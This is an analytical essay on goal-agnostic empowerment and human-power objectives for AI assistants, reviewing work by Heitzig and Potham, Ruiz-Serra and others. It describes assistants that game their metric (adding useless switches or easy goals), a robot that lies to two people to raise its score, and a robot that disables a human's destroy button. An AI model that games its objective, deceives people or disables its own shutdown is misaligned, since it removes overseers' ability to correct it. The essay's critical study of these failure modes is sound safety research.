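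In another layout, the assistant can freeze the bystander for four steps. Over the course of training, it did this more and more often, and the user's estimated empowerment rose as well. A likely reason is that the estimator assumes the bystander moves at random, getting in the user's way unpredictably, which lowers the information that the user's actions carry. But the simulated people in the experiment followed planned routes to their goals. If this explanation is right, the assistant froze the bystander partly to remove a disturbance that existed only in the estimator.

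### How hard these assistants searched

These systems searched very little by any of the usual measures of optimization pressure. Du and colleagues trained each copilot for 500 rounds before pairing it with a person, and it could choose among only six thruster commands. Yang and colleagues report that training one assistant takes about three minutes on a single graphics processor. Ellis and colleagues trained their models on each example once. The assistants could move boxes, carry onions, fire thrusters or suggest code. None of them could redesign the person's surroundings or add new details to control. The useless switches in the hall raised the score by adding such details.

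Within this range, more optimization sometimes helped. Myers and colleagues found that their standard assistant, which plans ahead, did far better than a greedy one that considered only the next reward. Giving the estimate more influence eventually hurt in Lunar Lander, where the copilot began to hover. Du and colleagues tested weights across six orders of magnitude, but they report landing rates only for the best weight and describe the hovering in words, so their results don't show where the landing rate began to fall or how the variance score was changing at that point.

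Yang and colleagues come closer, because they plotted both estimated empowerment and reward over 250 rounds of training. They also varied the assistant's powers across layouts, letting it push boxes, push and pull them, move any box from a distance, or freeze the bystander. But the layouts differed in other ways too, and in some the people no longer needed a key. The results therefore don't separate the effect of a larger policy space from that of a different layout.

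A direct test would give the assistant one new power at a time while keeping the room, the people and the estimator the same. At each stage, the researchers would train the assistant until its score stopped rising, then record how often people reached goals that were not used in training or in choosing settings. Some of these powers would need to raise the estimate without helping anyone, such as a supply of new switches. The assistants in these experiments had few such powers, so they were likely to get good results whether or not the measure would hold up under a stronger search.

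## Do better measures or milder maximization close the gap?

A designer who fears that a stronger search would exploit measured empowerment can change the measure or limit the search. Heitzig and Potham do both. Their objective is still goal-agnostic, but it scores how many goals a person could attain. Their assistant also uses soft maximization, so it is more likely to choose higher-scoring actions but doesn't always choose the top one.

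### Scoring attainment

A goal, in this framework, is a set of states, such as all the states in which Ann is in the second room. Her attainment capability for a goal $g$ in state $s$ is

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ 0 & \text{if the process ends in } s \text{, outside } g \\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The expectation averages over the next state $s'$, given what the assistant does and how Ann would act if she pursued $g$. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and Ann needs two steps to reach a room, her capability for that room is 0.81. If the second step has a 50% chance of failing permanently, her capability is 0.405.

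Heitzig and Potham start from conditions they think any such measure should meet. Capability should depend only on how likely each course of events is. It should be 0 exactly when pursuing the goal can never succeed, 1 once the person has reached it, and less than 1 before that, because a goal can lose its point while someone waits. It should also depend on the future only through the capabilities in the possible next states, which lets a program compute it by working backward from the end. More complicated formulas also meet these conditions, but Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest and call the choice pragmatic.

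Individual power combines the capabilities over all candidate goals:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Here $\zeta$ is a number above 1. The formula follows from conditions on how power should behave:

- Power depends on how attainable the goals are and never on which goals they are. This keeps the score goal-agnostic.
- A goal that is equally attainable in two situations has no effect on which of them ranks higher. This makes the formula a sum.
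- Adding a goal that Ann can't attain leaves her power unchanged.
- Power rises when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so a choice between two certain outcomes beats a choice between two coin tosses. This requires $\zeta > 1$.
- If every goal moves further away by the same delay, the ranking of situations stays the same. This forces the form $C^\zeta$.
- Power over two unrelated parts of life adds up. This forces the logarithm.

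The conditions don't fix $\zeta$ any further. Heitzig and Potham favor $\zeta = 2$, partly because of a symmetry. A person who can choose freely among $k$ outcomes has $\log_2 k$ bits of individual power. If chance picks the outcome instead, with all $k$ equally likely whatever the person does, they have $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$ bits, which is $-\log_2 k$ at $\zeta = 2$.

With the four colors as Ann's goals and $\zeta = 2$, the labeled panel scores 2 bits, the same as its empowerment. On the unlabeled panel each capability is 0.25, the four squares sum to 0.25, and the score is −2 bits. On the panel where each label names another color, every capability is 0 and the logarithm has no finite value. In the full framework every state belongs to some goal, so Ann has always attained at least one and her score can't fall below zero, but the panels still rank in the same order. In the hall, with the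 four rooms as goals, the doors score close to 2 bits, and no number of switches can score higher.

Heitzig and Potham also protect bystanders, such as the person whom the assistant cut off with a box in Yang and colleagues' experiment. They combine everybody's power into one score that gives the most weight to whoever has least:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The sum runs over people, and $\xi$ sets the aversion to inequality. Suppose $\xi = 1$, and Ann and Ben have 1 bit of power each. If the assistant takes Ann's only bit, no gain in Ben's power makes up for it. But raising two other people from 1 bit to more than 2 bits each would.

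### How many options are enough?

Suppose the assistant decides how many options to put on a menu, and each leads to a different goal. Ann is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 2$, so she picks the option she wants $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as often as any particular other one. With $k$ options, she gets what she wants with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta + k - 1)$. Another option adds a goal but makes her a little less likely to attain each of the others. Individual power is highest at about

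$$k \approx \frac{e^\beta - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

For $\beta = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$ this is 6.4, and the best whole number is 6.

| Options | Ann gets the one she wants | Individual power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 1 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| 50 | 13% | −0.22 | 5.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | −4.21 | 9.97 |

An assistant that maximized empowerment would add options without limit, while one that maximized individual power would stop at six options, where Ann still chooses the wrong one four times in ten.

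That error rate comes almost entirely from $\zeta$. At $\zeta = 2$, a person with the best long menu gets what they want just over half the time, however capable they are, because a more capable person gets a longer menu. At $\zeta = 4$, people get what they want about three-quarters of the time or more, and Ann's best menu has only two options. As $\zeta$ approaches 1, the best menu grows without limit. Choosing $\zeta = 2$ for its symmetry therefore also means choosing how often people should fail, and that choice is hard to defend by symmetry alone.

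The measure handles labels better than empowerment does. Suppose a robot can do task A or task B, and Ann wants one of them. If the robot labels two buttons and commits to obeying them, a careful Ann can get either task, which is worth 1 bit. If it just does task A, she has 0 bits. If it leaves the buttons unlabeled, she has to guess and has −1 bit. A robot maximizing the measure therefore labels the buttons. It may also ask for confirmation. If Ann gives the wrong command one time in ten and $\gamma$ is 0.99, asking her to confirm once raises her capability from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay.

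These results come from calculations in very small models. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* reports the only experiment, in which a simulated person stands behind a locked door in a grid and every open cell is a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This is encouraging, but Du and colleagues' assistants also cleared a simulated person's path using a crude estimate of empowerment, and the robot in this grid had no useless switches it could add.

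### Searching less hard

Under soft maximization, the assistant takes an action $a$ with a probability proportional to

$$2^{\beta_r Q(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the long-term human power, in bits, that it expects to follow. The designer sets $\beta_r$. At 0 the assistant acts at random, and at very high values it nearly always takes the top action. The grid experiment ended with a value of 5, which makes an action 32 times as likely as one that scores a bit lower.

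Heitzig and Potham avoid full maximization mainly because their metric will "almost certainly miss" some subtle but important aspects of power, and full maximization could drive those aspects to bad states. They see the choice of $\beta_r$ as a trade-off between two risks. If $\beta_r$ is low, the assistant will often do things that it correctly expects to disempower people, and if $\beta_r$ is high, the assistant will do whatever the metric overrates.

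The hall shows how unfavorable this trade can be. Suppose a soft maximizer scores the hall by empowerment, so that the seven switches are worth 9 bits and the doors 3.70. At $\beta_r = 5$, it powers the doors about once in 95 million tries. At $\beta_r = 1$, it powers them 2.5% of the time, and at 0.1, 41% of the time. But at 0.1 it chooses almost at random. When two options differ by one bit and the score is right, it picks the better one only 52% of the time. With 63 switches, a soft maximizer at 0.1 powers the doors only 27% of the time. Soft maximization helps when the metric's errors are small compared with the real differences between actions, but a strong search tends to find large errors.

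The protection also depends on how the designer lists the actions. If one action is best and 1,000 others are each one bit worse, an assistant with $\beta_r = 5$ takes the best one only 3% of the time. Splitting an action into a hundred trivial variants makes it about a hundred times as likely, relative to the others.

Soft maximization also can't rule out a disaster, because it gives every available action a probability above zero. *Model-Based Soft Maximization* describes a robot that opens boxes of switches and gives Ann the ones she can read. If some of the switches destroy the world, the robot has some chance of flipping one. At $\beta_r = 1$, a robot choosing between two actions takes one that scores 10 bits lower about one time in a thousand, so over a thousand such decisions it will probably do so at least once. A robot that accounts for its own mistakes will stop opening boxes once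 enough switches are dangerous. Lowering $\beta_r$ makes it stop sooner, but also makes it more likely to open the next box by mistake. The paper suggests that the robot plan as if its $\beta_r$ were low and then act with a higher one.

### Who writes the list of goals?

Individual power treats every candidate goal alike, so a part of life counts for more when whoever writes the list divides it into more goals. Suppose Ann's car and her film subscription have both stopped working, and the assistant can restore only one. Her list of goals contains watching each of 1,000 films and visiting her sister, which requires the car. Restoring the subscription gives her nearly 10 bits, and fixing the car gives her none. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that misspecification and manipulation can distort the score in this way, because some goals have many more variations than others or are much broader.

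Anyone who can edit the list can also raise the score without helping, by adding easy goals, because every attainable goal on the list raises individual power. Overlapping goals make this worse. A bedridden patient whom a machine keeps warm, fed and safe has attained three goals, which is worth 1.58 bits, without being able to influence anything. The 2025 version of the proposal suggests a list on which each course of events fulfills exactly one goal, which would prevent this, but the 2026 version has no such condition.

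Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, warn that a robot maximizing attainment can game the choice of its own goal family. They announce a companion manuscript on this failure and an architectural repair.

Heitzig and Potham describe one possible repair, which is to derive the list of goals from the world model instead of writing it separately. In the simplest case, every possible state is a goal. More generally, every possible continuation of events is a goal. In the hall, with the switches on, Ann can bring about 585 different continuations over three steps, counting shorter ones and the option of stopping at once. With the doors on, she can bring about 28. If she makes no mistakes and the discount is negligible, the switches score 9.2 bits and the doors 4.8. So the assistant powers the switches again, for the same reason that a maximizer of empowerment did.

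So attainment solves the problem of the hall only if someone judges that rooms matter and switch settings don't. That is still an improvement in one respect, because people can read and object to a list of goals much more easily than a neural network's description of states.

### Flattering models and useful lies

The assistant also needs a model of how Ann behaves, and errors in that model make the score wrong. Suppose it uses $\beta = 4$ when the true value is 2. It will then offer her 54 options, expect her to get the one she wants half the time, and credit her with 3.8 bits. She will actually get it 12% of the time, and her individual power is −0.3 bits. With the right model, the assistant would have offered her six options, and she would have succeeded 60% of the time.

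Nothing in the objective corrects this mistake, and parts of it encourage it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization* lets $\beta$ vary with the situation, which rewards the assistant for putting people in situations where they decide well. The assistant can get that reward by letting Ann sleep before a big decision, or by producing whatever signs raise the model's estimate of how clearly she is thinking. The paper also deliberately uses an unrealistic model of people. It assumes that they expect the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out, because this gives the robot a reason to make binding commitments. That may be a good way to get labeled buttons, but the resulting score is no longer a neutral estimate of what people can do. Heitzig and Potham want independent experts to attack the whole approach, including its world model, its goals and its model of human behavior.

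A perfectly accurate model brings a different problem. *Model-Based Soft Maximization* describes two people who can each cooperate or defect. If both defect, each gets what they want with probability 1/6. If only one defects, that person succeeds for certain and the other with probability 1/3. If both cooperate, each succeeds with probability 3/4. Each person does best by doing the opposite of what the other does, so when both have correct beliefs, one defects and the other cooperates.

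A robot that can choose what two players believe does better by convincing each that the other will defect, after which both cooperate. With $\zeta = 2$ and $\xi = 1$, the players' combined power is −1.8 bits with the lie and −3.3 bits without it. Soft maximization makes little difference, because at $\beta_r = 5$, counting only this decision, the robot still lies about 99% of the time.

The score measures attainment correctly here. The people's average chance of success rises from 67% to 75%, and the worse-off person gains the most. Real control has the same flaw as a standard, because it counts the outcomes people get but not whether they understood the choice they were making. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing any difference between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts. That might work, but it adds honesty to the objective as a separate term, because counting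 attainable goals doesn't produce it.

### Would the robot let Ann destroy it?

Heitzig and Potham also ask whether their robot would let a person switch it off. Suppose Ann can attain 100 goals while the robot is running and 90 while it is paused or destroyed. A working pause button adds one more goal, and so does a working destroy button. The robot can disable either button. At each step, it expects Ann to pause it with one fixed probability and to destroy it with another. It can resume work after being paused but not after being destroyed.

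For most values of these numbers, the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the score's two inequality parameters set to 1, it does this if Ann pauses it in fewer than about one step in eleven, unless she is very unlikely to destroy it. If she pauses it in one step in a hundred, it leaves the destroy button working only if it expects her to press that button in fewer than about one step in 1,200.

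A more useful robot tolerates less. If Ann could attain only 50 goals without it, and the destroy button is off, it keeps the pause button only if she pauses it in fewer than about one step in a hundred. If she could attain only 10, the limit is about one in 800. (The 2026 paper describes these numbers as bits, but its formulas treat them as counts, as the 2025 version did. If they were bits, a robot worth 10 bits would disable its pause button unless Ann paused it in fewer than about one step in 1,000.)

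Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that disabling a button is undesirable, because the robot does it only when it raises people's power by the robot's own metric. They have a point, since if the robot runs a machine that keeps Ann alive, she is better off without a destroy button that she might press by accident. Engineers cover dangerous switches for the same reason.

But the calculation assumes that the robot helps and that Ann presses the buttons at a fixed rate, whatever the robot is doing. People want a destroy button mainly in case the robot is doing harm without recognizing it, and they would be most likely to press it then. The model leaves out this case. It also counts the ability to destroy the robot as one goal among about a hundred, although that ability may protect all the others.

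The measure seems more at fault than our intuition. If the robot is right about its usefulness, disabling the button keeps some goals within Ann's reach. If it is wrong, she loses the means of correcting it, and the robot's own estimate of its usefulness can't show which case she is in. Heitzig and Potham's possible remedy is to have the robot plan for a small chance that it becomes corrupted and starts to minimize people's power. This should give it a reason to leave the destroy button working, although they don't calculate that case.

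### Measuring without rewarding

An assistant has less reason to exploit a score that it isn't trying to raise. Heitzig and Potham mention an assistant that does what its user wants but may not take actions that would lower people's long-term power. Such an assistant would have no reason to raise the score for its own sake. When a useful task threatened to lower the score, however, it would still look for low-effort ways to hold it up, such as adding easy goals to the list. A rule against any decrease might also leave the assistant with no permitted action.

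Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a measurement that developers could take from records of how people use a system. It needs two statistics. One is $\bar P$, the share of occasions on which people get the goal they were pursuing. The other is $\bar K$, the average number of candidate goals that come true on an occasion, whether anyone was pursuing them or not. With $N$ candidate goals, $\bar K/N$ is the success rate that chance alone would produce. Goal revelation (how much an observer learns about the person's goal) is then at least

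$$d\big(\bar P \,\big\|\, \bar K/N\big), \qquad d(p\|q) = p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

They call this the satisfaction floor. If Ann gets the color she wants 90% of the time and one of her four colors comes up each time, chance would give her 25%, and the floor is

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.25} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.75} \approx 1.37 \text{ bits}$$

out of a possible 2. This equals the floor that their chain of inequalities gives for the same case, but the new version also works when goals overlap. If two of the four goals came true on an average occasion, chance alone would satisfy Ann half the time, and the same 90% would guarantee only 0.53 bits.

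The floor guarantees revelation, which is weaker than attainment. With chance at 25%, it behaves like this:

| Ann gets what she pursues | Satisfaction floor (bits) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.37 |
| 50% | 0.21 |
| 25% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.10 |
| 0% | 0.42 |

The floor rises again at the lowest success rates because an observer can also learn something about a goal from a system that always misses it. The panel on which every label names another color would score twice as high as one that works half the time. A developer who watches only the floor could mistake a system that now works against its users for one that is recovering, so the success rate has to be reported with it.

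Ruiz-Serra and colleagues hope the floor will help people notice gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human control as AI systems take over more decisions. But the floor could miss an important form of this loss. If Ann stops trying to get into rooms that never open, her recorded success rate rises while her control stays low. This would violate the theorem's assumption that she is equally likely to pursue any goal on the list, but the two statistics alone wouldn't reveal the change. The floor also depends on someone correctly recording which goal she was pursuing and whether she attained it.

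They advise against training a system on the floor, because "rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement". If the records rely on Ann's account of what she wanted, an assistant can raise her success rate by persuading her that she wanted what she got. It can also steer her toward easy goals. The assistant needn't understand the theorem to do either, since training would favor any habit that happened to raise the number.

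A developer who keeps the floor out of the reward but builds fifty assistants and releases the one with the highest floor is still optimizing it, though much less intensively than if it were in the reward. Using the floor as an alarm puts less optimization pressure on it than using it to rank candidates. Developers could also ask volunteers to pursue goals drawn at random from the list, so that neither the volunteers nor the assistant chooses which goals the records contain.
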